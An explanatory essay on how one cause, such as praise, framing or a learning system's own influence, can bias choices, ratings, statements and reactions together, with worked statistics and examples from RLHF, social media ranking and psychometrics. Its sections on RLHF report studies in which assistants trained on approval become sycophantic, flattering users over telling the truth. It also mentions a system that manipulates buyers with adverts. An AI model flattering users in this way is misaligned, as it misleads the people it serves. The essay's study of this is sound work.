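# Distortions that bias every signal of human preference at once

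## The signals that preferences are read from, and the errors they can share

Nobody can observe a preference directly, so economists, survey researchers, online platforms and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) infer what people want from indirect evidence. The four main *signals* of preference are what people choose, what they say they want, how they rate things and how they react emotionally. Each can mislead, as when people buy on impulse, give polite answers to surveys or rate films highly because their friends liked them.

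Analysts therefore often combine several signals, a practice called *triangulation*, hoping that the signals' different errors will expose or cancel one another. Triangulation is unreliable when a single cause biases all the signals in the same direction. The signals then agree but are all wrong, and an analyst who takes their agreement as confirmation becomes more confident in the error.

### Four signals from one person

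Suppose Maria plans to open a café and asks an AI assistant to assess the plan, and the assistant writes two answers. In answer A, it mostly praises the idea and Maria's flair, and mentions in passing that the costs deserve a second look. In answer B, it warns that the rent would take half of the expected revenue and that the café will probably close within a year. B is correct, and Maria mainly wants a café that stays open, so B serves her better.

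Her *choice* is the answer she continues the conversation from. Her *stated preference* is what she tells a researcher who asks what she wants from an assistant. Her *ratings* are the scores she gives the two answers, and her *emotional reaction* is her smile or frown as she reads them. Research on learning from human feedback makes similar distinctions. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) separates 1-to-10 scores for single items from comparisons of two items. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) has a separate category, "reactions", for implicit responses to something a person has just observed. Scores and comparisons are both ratings in a broad sense, because both judge quality without committing the person to anything.

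AI developers rely heavily on such judgments. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a developer pays people, called *annotators*, to compare pairs of responses to the same prompt. A second model, the *reward model*, learns from these comparisons to predict which response people will prefer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard formula. The reward model gives each response a score r, and the probability that an annotator prefers A to B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

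P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

A gap of zero gives a probability of 50%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. The developer then adjusts the assistant to produce responses that score highly, with a penalty for straying too far from the original model. The formula doesn't distinguish between reasons for preferring a response. If annotators prefer A because it flatters them, the reward model learns to give flattery high scores, and training pushes the assistant towards *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user more than is warranted.

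Experiments with real assistants suggest that some signals do lean towards A. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one language model four personas, including an "objective" one told to put accuracy before agreement, a strongly sycophantic one, and a baseline with no special instructions. When a simulated user pressed the model to change its answers, the objective persona was accurate 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic persona 8.7%. About 400 people then either discussed policy questions with one of the personas or received its feedback on their emails. They rated the objective persona less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. Yet in an earlier international survey that Naveed and Fain cite, truthfulness was the value people mentioned most often when asked what they expect of AI. These results show that two signals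 can point in different directions, but the ratings and the survey answers came from different people, so they do not show anyone contradicting themselves.

People's choices favor sycophantic assistants, as their ratings do. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment in which 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to explain that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than people who chose another assistant to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) likewise found that people rated a sycophantic model's quality higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

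People's preference for flattery has limits, though. Naveed and Fain found that the sycophantic personas did not get significantly higher ratings than the baseline, which was already fairly agreeable, and participants in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) did not want more sycophancy than the baseline model gave them. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined three collections of human comparisons and found that the preferred responses were only somewhat more validating on average. The largest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Preferring the agreeable answer is therefore not always a mistake, and the analyst has to find out when it is.

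### Noise, signal-specific distortion and shared distortion

*Random noise* is error with no consistent direction. For example, Maria might click on the wrong answer, or give the same text a 7 on Monday and an 8 on Tuesday. Averaging many judgments reduces this error.

A *signal-specific distortion* is a systematic error that affects only one signal. For example, if the screen always shows answer A on top and Maria tends to continue from whichever answer comes first, her choices will be biased toward A. Collecting more of her choices will not remove this bias. But if she also rates each answer on a separate screen, her ratings will not have the same bias, and an analyst who compares the two signals will notice that they disagree.

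A *shared distortion* is an error that a single cause produces in several or all signals, in the same direction. Suppose the praise in answer A makes Maria feel competent. She smiles, continues from A, gives it a 9 against a 6 for B, and tells the researcher that an encouraging assistant is what she needs. To an analyst who knows nothing about the café's finances, she looks exactly like someone who wants encouragement more than advice. A fifth signal would not help if the praise affected it too. The strength of her consistency as evidence depends on how independent the errors in the signals are.

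### Why behavior alone cannot identify the error

Even complete data about Maria's behavior would not settle both what she wants and where she goes wrong without further assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide a person into two parts. A *reward function*, R, gives a number to every action in every situation and represents what the person wants. A *planner*, p, turns the reward function into behavior and contains all of the person's rationality and biases. Applying p to R produces the person's complete pattern of behavior, π, so p(R) = π. The observer knows π perfectly and tries to recover p and R from it.

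Their first theorem is that for any behavior and any reward function whatsoever, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line: choose the planner that produces π no matter which reward function it receives. Observation therefore rules out no goal at all. Three extreme pairings fit everything that Maria does:

- She is fully rational. Each action she takes has a reward of 1, every other action has a reward of 0, and she always takes the best one. She chose A, so A was what she wanted.
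- She is fully anti-rational. The rewards have the opposite sign, and she unfailingly picks the option she likes least.
- She is indifferent. Every reward is zero, and her planner just happens to produce this behavior.

No sensible person would accept these accounts, but we can't reject them for the usual scientific reason, that a simpler explanation exists. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pairing by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Applying p to R produces the behavior in one short step, so no pairing that fits the behavior can be much simpler than the behavior itself. A short program can also construct each of the extreme pairings from the behavior, so their complexity is close to the minimum. A sensible account of Maria has to contain more information, including how far praise sways her, on which subjects and in which moods. Armstrong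 and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a social security number, changes how much people will pay for goods. A full account of that bias would have to explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

Simplicity also cannot distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite. If the planner p and the reward R are both reversed, they produce the same behavior as before, and their description is about as long.

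Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible pairings are more complex than the extreme ones, and support this with qualitative arguments. The sign reversal does not depend on this conjecture. Both results depend on the choice of a "reasonable" programming language, a term nobody has defined precisely.

The same problem arises in other fields. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that economists who estimate preferences from sequences of choices can always fit the data perfectly with a trivial estimate, which sets the reward of an action equal to the logarithm of how often people take it. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) proved a narrower result about people who learn by trial and error. If a person mistakes 40% of failures for successes and an option succeeds half the time, their choices will follow the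 same pattern as those of an unbiased person whose option succeeds 70% of the time, so an observer cannot distinguish the two from their choices, however many they see. They also showed that an observer who can intervene, by making an option fail repeatedly, can detect confirmation bias, because a person with that bias keeps choosing the option. The same test can miss a bias that does not depend on what the person already believes.

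Opposite goals can also produce the same behavior in ordinary situations. In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice has a very strong poker hand, Bob is betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand.

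To choose between such accounts, an observer needs a *normative assumption*, which is an assumption about which parts of behavior express preferences and which are mistakes. The essay *Normative assumptions* gives the example "stated regret is accurate". Under that assumption, Maria's regret when the café closes is evidence that choosing A was a mistake, while without it her regret is just more behavior to interpret. People constantly make such assumptions about one another, and their verdicts often match. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as a sign that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation. The match is far from complete, though. People disagree about the rational response to some well-known gambling puzzles, and the order of survey questions can change how a person describes their own values.

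*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) gets around the problem in practice by studying behavior on tasks whose rewards the researcher already knows. In a driving task, for instance, the researcher can assume that hitting obstacles is bad and infer the driver's skill from the collisions. This approach still depends on a normative assumption, which now lies in the researcher's labels and in the expectation that people err in similar ways on tasks without labels.

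### Comparing what people do with what they approve of

Sammy Martin proposed a form of triangulation in a comment on an essay by Armstrong (2020), *Learning human preferences*. People sometimes disapprove of what they do. If the same preferences lie behind their actions and their approval, Martin argued, then any difference between the two must come from bias. In simplified form:

action = preference + bias in acting

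approval = preference + bias in approving

Subtracting one line from the other removes the preference and leaves the difference between the biases. Martin gives the example of impatience, where people discount the future more steeply in their actions than in their stated preferences. Maria might likewise continue from answer A today and disapprove of that choice a week later.

Martin stated that the proposal requires biases to vary more between the two signals than preferences and beliefs do. If Maria approves of everything she does, her approval makes the estimate of her preference more precise but contains no information about her biases. A difference between the signals also doesn't show which one is at fault, so somebody still has to label some examples of bias. Martin expected triangulation to need fewer labels than a single signal does, and considered how many fewer an empirical question.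 Subtracting one signal from the other also removes any bias of equal size in both signals along with the preference, and the analyst will then count that bias as part of what the person wants.

Armstrong's essay describes a more basic difficulty, which is that extra data, such as what people say or write about their preferences, is itself behavior. One of the simplest explanations of everything a person does and says is still that they are perfectly rational and that their words are "speech acts", said for effect, like a dishonest politician's. When Maria tells a researcher that she values candor, she may be reporting a preference, or she may be trying to sound sensible. In Armstrong's optimistic scenario, a few labeled examples of biases teach an algorithm enough to read the rest of human writing as information about preferences. In the pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases are too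 entangled for a few examples to separate them. Armstrong notes that anchoring, for example, is formally very close to a taste.

*Future directions for ambitious value learning*, a research overview, describes how an analyst can combine signals by assuming that conclusions from speech and action should mostly agree, and adding a rule for cases where they do not. Combining signals this way reduces the number of normative assumptions but does not remove the need for them.

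### Engagement and stated preference on social media

Comparing signals has worked for social media. Platforms usually rank posts by predicted *engagement*, meaning clicks, replies, shares and time spent, treating behavior as a sign of what users want. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They shuffled the two sets together and asked the user, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see more like it.

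Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than without it. Users rated the algorithm's selection only slightly higher than the most recent tweets (by 0.06 standard deviations), and they rated its political tweets lower (by 0.18). The algorithm's selection also expressed more anger (0.47), its political tweets were more hostile to the opposing side (0.24), and users felt worse about that side after reading them. An analyst with only engagement data would have concluded that the ranking gave people what they wanted.

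Calling the gap a distortion of engagement still requires the normative assumption that a considered answer is closer to a person's preference than a reflex is. Economists have traditionally trusted choices over survey answers, and there is still no agreement on which conditions count as undistorted.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, narrowed down where the divergence arises by studying 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter), recruited in the autumn of 2024. The values in posts from accounts that people followed correlated positively with the users' self-stated values (0.30), but the values that the algorithm amplified correlated negatively (−0.15). Likes and reposts matched people's stated values fairly well, but replies matched them poorly, perhaps because people often reply to argue. X has given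 a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. This looks like a distortion specific to replies, although the evidence on individual behavior is thin (961 actions by 149 people) and Epstein and colleagues did not test the cause directly.

In an exploratory analysis, Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each user's twenty or so tweets by stated preference. Anger and partisanship fell, but the fall in partisanship came almost entirely from removing tweets by the other political side. Hostility towards the user's own side went down, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Users may therefore favor their own side in considered answers as well as in clicks. Milli and colleagues suggest that this could be partly a deliberate preference, but it could also be a shared distortion, and comparing these two signals cannot show which it is.

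### Causes that reach every signal

Triangulation fails when one cause affects every signal that the analyst compares. Five causes can do this.

*Framing*, the wording or presentation of options, shapes how a person understands them before that person chooses, rates or reacts. *Motivated reasoning* leads people to judge evidence by whether they like the conclusion, so a welcome answer seems better argued as well as more pleasant. *Social desirability* is the wish to make a good impression, and it can affect actions as well as words when people believe others are watching. *Limited attention* causes people to overlook features, such as a line about rent in a long answer, which then don't affect any of their responses. *Influence by the learning system itself* occurs when a system changes the people it learns from, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's example of a system that shows people manipulative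 advertisements and then infers from their purchases that they really like the products.

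## How much agreement between signals proves

Signals can agree because a person really has the preference they indicate, or because one of these causes has biased them all in the same direction. How strongly agreement favors the first explanation depends on the errors in the signals, as a simple statistical model shows.

### A model with a shared distortion

Let i stand for an option, such as answer A, and k for a signal, such as ratings. The reading of option i on signal k is

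reading(i, k) = v(i) + λ(k) × d(i) + e(i, k)

Here v(i) is the option's true value to the person, and d(i) is the shared distortion of that option, such as the boost answer A gets from praise. The *loading* λ(k) is how strongly the distortion affects signal k. A signal with a loading of 1 includes the full distortion, and one with a loading of 0 includes none of it. e(i, k) is random noise. The model assumes that all signals use the same scale.

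A distortion that is equal for all options doesn't change how they compare. Suppose that answer A is worth 5 to Maria and B is worth 6, and that a good mood adds 2 points to everything she reads. The readings rise to 7 and 8, and B still leads by 1. The distortion enters signal k's comparison of A with B only as λ(k) × (d(A) − d(B)), which is zero when the distortion is the same for both options. A uniform distortion can still mislead an analyst about absolute questions, such as whether Maria wants an assistant at all. Rankings can go wrong when the distortion differs between the options, as it does when only one answer contains praise.

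Suppose that praise adds 2 points to A and nothing to B, that every loading is 1, and that the noise in each reading has a standard deviation of 1. The readings of A center on 7 and those of B on 6. On a single signal, the gap between them has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of √2, so the signal has about a 76% chance of wrongly ranking A first. Averaging n signals divides the noise by √n but leaves the mean gap at 1. The following table compares the chance of a wrong ranking with and without the distortion.

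| Number of signals averaged | Wrong ranking, no distortion | Wrong ranking, praise adds 2 to A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 76% |
| 4 | 8% | 92% |
| 16 | 0.2% | 99.8% |

Averaging removes the noise equally well in both columns, but in the last column B could rank first only because of noise. Unanimity is no safeguard either. A ranks first on all four signals about a third of the time, and B does so about 0.3% of the time, so when the four are unanimous, they are wrong in 99 cases out of 100.

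Analysts more often measure agreement as a correlation over many options. Suppose Maria judges several hundred answers, and that the true value, the distortion and the noise in each signal vary independently across the answers, each with a variance of 1. Without the distortion, two signals share only the true value, and their correlation is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.50. With it, they share the distortion too, and the correlation rises to (1 + 1)/(1 + 1 + 1) = 0.67. An analyst who chose between the two sets of signals by their internal agreement would therefore choose the distorted set, even though it is a worse guide to what Maria wants. The distortion lowers the correlation between the average of four signals and the true value from 1/√(1 + 1/4) = 0.89 to 1/√(1 + 1 + 1/4) = 0.67.

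Collecting more signals does not fix this. As more are added, the correlation between the average of the distorted signals and true value approaches 0.71 but never exceeds it. In this example, a single undistorted signal has a correlation of 0.71.

Extra signals make the ranking of A and B worse in the first example but make the average slightly better in the second, because the second example covers many pairs of answers. In about half of the pairs, the distortion favors the better answer, and in about a quarter it favors the worse answer but is too small to reverse the order. Extra signals help in all of those pairs. In the remaining quarter, the distortion reverses the order, and each additional signal makes the error more certain.

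The analyst cannot tell from the correlations alone which situation they are in. If Maria's true values had a variance of 2 and there were no distortion, two signals would also correlate at 0.67, and their variances would not change. No amount of such data can distinguish a person with strong preferences from one with weaker preferences and a distortion shared by the signals. This is a statistical analogue of Armstrong and Mindermann's result about planners and rewards.

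Subtracting one signal from another, as Martin proposed, reveals more of a shared distortion when it affects the two signals unequally. If praise affects Maria's choices half as strongly as her ratings, half of the distortion in her ratings remains in the difference. Shared distortions are hardest to find when they affect every signal equally.

### The effective number of signals

A standard formula converts correlated signals into an equivalent number of independent ones. If n signals are equally noisy and every pair of errors has a correlation of r, their average is as precise as the average of

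n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

signals with independent errors. In the second example, each error consists of the distortion and the noise, with equal variances, so r is 0.5. Four signals are then worth 4/2.5 = 1.6 independent ones, and sixteen are worth 1.9. The ceiling is 1/r, or 2 in this case, however many signals the analyst adds. Even a modest r of 0.1 sets a ceiling of 10.

The r in the formula is the correlation between errors, which nobody can observe directly. The correlation between readings is easy to compute, but it mixes agreement about the true value with agreement in error. Using it as r penalizes signals for being accurate, while setting r to zero treats every signal as independent evidence. Choosing a defensible value requires some knowledge of what causes the errors. The formula also treats the distortion as equally likely to favor either option. When its direction is known, as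 with flattery, counting effective signals understates the problem, because the average is biased as well as imprecise.

### Independence in reward learning

Systems that learn from several kinds of human feedback usually make an assumption about r. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) stated this assumption in its most general form in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. They treat every piece of human behavior as a choice from a set of options, which may be implicit. Someone who switches off a robot, for example, has chosen "off" over doing nothing. The analyst translates each option into something the robot could do, such as stopping where it is or carrying on, and assumes that the person tends to choose options with a higher reward. The probability of choosing option c is proportional to e^(β × r(c)), where r(c) is the option's reward and β is a *rationality coefficient*. The person chooses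 at random when β is zero and almost never errs when it is very high. RLHF's formula for comparing two responses is the special case with two options and a β of 1.

The method covers demonstrations, comparisons, spoken instructions, physical corrections and even the state in which people have left a room. It also makes them easy to combine. The robot computes the probability of each piece of feedback under a candidate reward, then multiplies the probabilities to find how well that reward explains all the evidence. Jeon and colleagues state that this requires the pieces of feedback to be *conditionally independent* given the reward, meaning that once the person's preferences are known, one piece of feedback should contain no further information about another.

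A shared distortion violates this condition. Suppose an analyst already knows that answer B serves Maria better, and then sees her smile at A. The smile is still a reason to expect a high rating for A, because the praise causes both.

Ignoring the correlation between signals quickly leads to overconfidence. Suppose each of Maria's four signals, taken alone, favors A by odds of 3 to 1. Multiplying the odds, which assumes independent errors, gives 3⁴, or 81 to 1, a confidence of nearly 99%. If the four signals are copies of one another, the correct odds are still 3 to 1, or 75%. In an intermediate case, where the errors are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5 and the four readings are identical, the exponent is the effective number of signals, 1.6. The odds are then 3^1.6, or about 6 to 1.

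Assuming that signals are independent also affects which questions a system asks. Jeon and colleagues show how a robot can request the type of feedback it expects to learn most from. In their simulations, demonstrations were most informative at first, and comparisons were most informative later, for fine-tuning. A robot that assumes independence will overestimate what it can learn from a second signal with the same distortion as the first, and may use its questions to confirm an error. Jeon and colleagues warn that if the robot's model of the human is wrong, adapting to feedback can produce a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand.

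One way to weaken the assumption that feedback is reliable is to estimate its reliability, β, from data. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, did this separately for each type of feedback. They gave people a known goal, estimated β from how well their feedback served it, and used that β to learn unknown goals. In one study, seven users moved through a grid with deliberately slippery controls. Fitting β improved learning from their demonstrations but made no difference to learning from their comparisons, which they found easy. It helped most when the system could choose between the two types of feedback. Overestimating β was much more harmful than underestimating it, because overestimating it made the system fit its estimate of the goal to people's mistakes.

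Fitting β helps less against systematic error. When simulated people focused too much on immediate rewards, the fitted model beat the default but often remained far behind a model that knew the exact bias. When they overestimated the chance of good outcomes, fitting gave no improvement. Ghosal and colleagues had expected the most benefit where a bias affects the types of feedback unequally, which lets one type make up for another. β cannot undo a shared distortion because it controls how much weight a signal gets, not which option the signal favors. If all of Maria's signals favor A, a lower β makes the system less sure of A, but the system still ranks A first.

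### Methods that respond to disagreement

In *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) address the opposite problem, in which the signals conflict. In their example, Alice says she wants avocado toast because it is healthy, but she nearly always eats cake. A system that learns from what she says becomes confident that she wants toast, and one that learns from her choices becomes confident that she wants cake. Multiplying the two probabilities and rescaling may give a meaningless result, because every possible reward is very unlikely according to one source or the other. Krasheninnikov and colleagues argue that a system combining the sources should instead become less certain, since at least one of them is confidently wrong.

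Multitask Inverse Reward Design, a method from Krasheninnikov and colleagues, starts with the two rewards that the sources suggest. It picks a random proportion, such as 30%, and simulates behavior in which 30% of the action sequences pursue the first reward and 70% pursue the second. It then infers the single reward that best explains this mixture. Repeating this with other proportions yields a range of rewards that produce behavior between that of the two originals. The researchers prove that following any reward in the range is, by the person's true standards, no worse than following the worse of the two sources. This guarantee is valuable when one source is right, but if a shared distortion has corrupted both, the worse source may be very bad and the better one hardly an improvement.

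Krasheninnikov and colleagues require their method to follow its two sources where they agree, because a robot that doubted everything would never act. For example, if both sources imply using soap to wash dishes, the robot doesn't need to ask about soap. They acknowledge that this requirement "might be problematic" when both sources agree on something undesirable. They also note that the more a system trusts its sources to be informative, the less protection it has against errors in them.

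Their toy kitchen illustrates the tradeoff. The robot can turn flour into pasta, or into dough, which it can then make into cake or toast. One source strongly favors cake and the other strongly favors toast, while both slightly favor pasta. The main method makes dough because both strongly favored dishes need it, but the robot can then no longer make pasta. A more cautious variant keeps the flour. It assumes that each source may be wrong about each dish *independently*, so the strong ratings for cake and toast could both be errors, and pasta might be the real preference.

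When two sources give identical weights to every dish, even the cautious variant gains nothing, because it only considers values that at least one source has suggested. In another test, a written reward favored cake, and so did a reward inferred from a cake already in the kitchen. Six of the seven methods tested baked another cake. The seventh treated both sources as noisy measurements and allowed for the possibility that the person disliked cake. Krasheninnikov and colleagues counted this as a failure, correctly, since the sources were supposed to be informative. But a person whose two signals shared a distortion would have needed a method that allowed for both being wrong about cake, and none of the other six could do that.

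### Campbell and Fiske's matrix

Psychologists met the problem decades earlier, when they tried to establish whether personality tests measured the traits they were named after. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argued that agreement between two tests is evidence of validity only if the tests use independent methods, because every test score reflects both the trait and the method of measuring it. Edward Thorndike had noticed in 1920 that ratings of teachers' intelligence and ratings of their voices correlated at 0.63, which was too high to be plausible. Raters who had a good impression of a teacher were apparently giving that teacher higher ratings on everything, an error known as the *halo effect*.

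Campbell and Fiske's remedy was to measure several traits by several methods and to set out all the correlations in one table, the *multitrait-multimethod matrix*. They proposed four criteria:

1. Measurements of one trait by different methods should correlate substantially.
2. These correlations should be higher than those between different traits measured by different methods.
3. They should also be higher than those between different traits measured by the same method.
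4. The traits should show the same pattern of relationships whichever methods are used.

The first criterion is ordinary agreement. The other three check whether the agreement is specific to the trait, and many published tests failed them. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, peer ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with peer ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. Much of the correlation between the ratings probably came from the raters' general opinion of each child, so the ratings alone could have misled someone into concluding that courteous children are honest. Animal research had the same weakness. In a 1937 study that measured drives with an activity wheel, hunger and thirst correlated at 0.87, about as closely as repeated measurements of the same drive.

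Campbell and Fiske treated independence between methods as a matter of degree. They saw that when two methods overlap, all correlations between them rise, including those meant to demonstrate validity. The analyst can still check whether two measurements of the same trait agree more than measurements of different traits do. Campbell and Fiske concluded that this "relative validity" may be all anyone can hope for in practice.

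Campbell and Fiske illustrated the remaining ambiguity with tests of mechanical and electrical knowledge, each in a verbal and a pictorial version. In one analysis, a general factor common to all four tests accounted for 61% of the systematic variation, while the form of the questions and their subject accounted for much smaller shares. The general factor could be real technical competence, or it could be something the verbal and pictorial methods shared, such as the multiple-choice format or the test-takers' motivation. Campbell and Fiske considered it uninterpretable without more varied methods and less closely related traits.

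An analyst can apply the matrix to preferences by measuring several of them in the same group of people. Suppose a few hundred users choose, rate and describe what they want, and the analyst uses each signal to estimate how much each user likes encouragement, brevity and technical detail. A distortion that affects all three preferences, like a halo, will raise the correlations between *different* preferences on *different* signals, so the second criterion will detect it. It won't detect a distortion confined to one preference. If some users are more susceptible to praise than others, and this affects every signal of their liking for encouragement and nothing else, the matrix will make the preference for encouragement look well measured.

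Later researchers replaced the visual comparison with statistical models that estimate trait and method effects separately. According to Marsh and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, these models often fail to produce a stable solution, don't clearly separate trait from method, and come in several versions, with no agreement on which to use. Marsh and colleagues propose returning to an extended form of the original criteria.

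### How large shared method error is

Research on organizations relies heavily on surveys in which one employee answers all the questions, so researchers have argued for decades about how much error a shared method introduces. Podsakoff, Podsakoff and colleagues (2024), in *Common Method Bias*, consider the error large. They averaged the results of seven analyses of multitrait-multimethod data and attributed 41% of the variation in measurements to the trait, 24% to the method and 33% to random error. They also compared 233 correlations from 59 meta-analyses. When one person supplied both measurements, the correlation was on average 1.6 to 2.5 times as high as when different people did, depending on whether the traits were positive or negative. Collecting the two measurements at different times had a much smaller effect.

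That last contrast suggests that much of the error comes from the person and persists from one occasion to the next, which is a problem for triangulating preferences. A researcher who studies leadership can ask the leader's colleagues, but choices, statements, ratings and reactions are evidence of what Maria wants only if they come from Maria.

*Method Variance in Organizational Research Truth or Urban Legend?* (Spector, 2006) called the belief that a shared method automatically inflates correlations an oversimplification that had become an "urban legend". *Methodological Threat or Myth?* (Bozionelos and Simmering, 2022) reviewed the later evidence and agreed that the danger is small. It cites a more recent estimate that method accounts for 18% of the variation. It also cites a simulation by Fuller and colleagues (2016) in which, with typical questionnaires, a shared method produced misleadingly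 high correlations only when it accounted for more than about 60% of the variation. Random error, which lowers correlations, largely canceled the inflation in practice.

Some arithmetic shows how both sides can find support. If we use the averages from Podsakoff and colleagues and assume that two measurements share all their method error, the observed correlation is 0.41 times the true one, plus 0.24. Two unrelated traits would then appear to correlate at 0.24, while two traits with a true correlation of 0.6 would appear to correlate at 0.49. The shared error creates a correlation in the first case, but in the second it doesn't fully offset the reduction caused by random error. The assumption that all method error is shared is probably too pessimistic, though. Bozionelos and Simmering report that the median published correlation in human resources and related fields is 0.16, and such low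 values would be rare if shared error added 0.24 to every correlation.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as the truth. A researcher who treats the correlation between two people's answers as correct, and any extra correlation within one person's answers as error, is assuming that the second person is a good source. Bozionelos and Simmering give the example of a manager who can list the official personnel policies. An employee's job satisfaction may depend on the policies as the employee experiences them, so the employee could be the better source for both the policies and the satisfaction. They also note that three research teams analyzed the same datasets around 1990 and reached three different verdicts because they made different assumptions about how method error works.

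The two sides also disagree about the detection tests. Bozionelos and Simmering are reassured that published studies rarely find a problem when they test for one. The most popular test checks whether a single factor accounts for most of the variation in a survey. Podsakoff and colleagues reject it as too insensitive, while Bozionelos and Simmering cite simulations in which it raised false alarms. *Interaction Effects May Indeed Be Artifacts of Common Method Variance* (2026) challenges a widespread belief, which Bozionelos and Simmering had repeated, that a common method cannot make one variable falsely appear to change the effect of another.

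This dispute matters less for someone combining signals of a single preference. The reassuring argument relies on random error to offset the inflation, but averaging several signals removes random error. The value of combining them then depends on method error's share of the total error. With 24% method error and 33% random error, that share is 0.42, and if the method error were common to all four signals, they would be worth about 1.8 independent ones. The skeptics' lower estimate of 18% method error, which came with 42% random error, gives a share of 0.30 and about 2.1 independent signals. The actual loss depends on how much of the error the signals have in common, and averages from workplace surveys do not settle that for choices, ratings and smiles. Spector recommended giving up the general notion of method error and studying the specific biases that arise when a particular method measures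 a particular thing. That advice suits preferences well, since praise, framing and inattention are likely to affect each signal to quite different degrees.

### Agreement between instruments in economics

Economists face a similar difficulty when they estimate causes. To measure how schooling affects wages, they may use an *instrument*, a variable that changes how long people stay in school but has no other connection with their wages. Distance to the nearest college is a common candidate. With two instruments, they can estimate the effect twice and test whether the estimates differ by more than chance would explain. Denis Sargan introduced such a test in 1958, and Lars Peter Hansen generalized it in 1982.

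Suppose that a year of schooling really raises wages by 8%, and that the economist uses distance to college and local tuition fees as instruments. Suppose also that richer families tend to live near colleges and in places with low fees, and that their children would earn more in any case. Both estimates might then be 12%. The test would detect no conflict, because it examines only the difference between the estimates, and their shared error of 4 points cancels out. A difference between the estimates would show that at least one instrument is faulty, or that the two affect different kinds of people. If the estimates match, the instruments may both be valid or both be biased by the same amount. Econometrics textbooks therefore warn that passing the test does not establish validity, and that the case for at least one instrument has to rest on knowledge of how it works.

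### When varied evidence confirms more

Philosophers of science have long held that varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly than repetitive evidence does. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann found exceptions in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). In a simple version of their model, a reliable source always reports the truth, while an unreliable source gives a positive report with a fixed probability *a*, whatever the truth is. The investigator does not know which kind of source it is.

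Suppose we want to know whether answer A serves Maria better. We start with even odds and give each signal a 20% chance of being reliable. If unreliable signals favor A half the time, two favorable reports from independent signals raise the odds to 2.25 to 1, while two from the same signal raise them only to 2 to 1. But if unreliable signals favor A just 20% of the time, two reports from the same signal are stronger evidence, giving odds of about 7 to 1 compared with about 5 to 1 for independent signals. This is because an unreliable signal would seldom favor A twice in a row, so the repetition is evidence that the signal is reliable, which makes both of its reports stronger evidence for A.

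Consistency can therefore be a reason for trust, but only if an unreliable signal would probably have been inconsistent. A strong shared distortion means this condition no longer holds. If praise makes every unreliable signal favor A, then a is 1, and the first favorable report raises the odds to just 1.25 to 1. When the same cause determines whether all of Maria's signals are reliable, they behave like a single source, however different they look. After the first favorable signal, the second, third and fourth are certain to be favorable too, whether or not A serves her better, so the odds stay at 1.25 to 1.

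## Checking for framing effects

Framing is the easiest of the five causes to test for, because an analyst can reword a description without changing what it describes. In the strict sense, framing means describing the same facts in different words, so that a careful reader could work out either description from the other. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* gives the example of ground beef described as either 80% lean or 20% fat. If people value the beef more under one description, the wording must be causing the difference.

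### The disease problem

The best-known example comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked people to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people, and to choose between two programs. One group read these options:

- Program A will save 200 people.
- Program B has a 1/3 probability of saving all 600 people and a 2/3 probability of saving nobody.

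Another group read about the same programs in terms of deaths:

- Under program C, 400 people will die.
- Under program D, there is a 1/3 probability that nobody will die and a 2/3 probability that all 600 will die.

In the first group, 72% chose the certain outcome, program A. In the second, 78% chose the gamble, program D, and 22% chose program C, which is identical to A. Changing the wording from lives saved to deaths therefore reduced support for the certain outcome by 50 percentage points.

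Later studies have replicated the effect, but found it smaller. Rachev, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic*, gave the problem to 88,181 people in 47 countries, asking them to imagine the disease in their own country. They found an effect of 0.69 standard deviations, compared with about 1.2 when Tversky and Kahneman's percentages are converted to the same scale. Many Labs, a project that tested about 6,300 people before the pandemic, found an effect of 0.60. In the 2021 study, the effect was smaller among people who recognized the problem, and slightly larger among those who felt stressed or worried about the virus.

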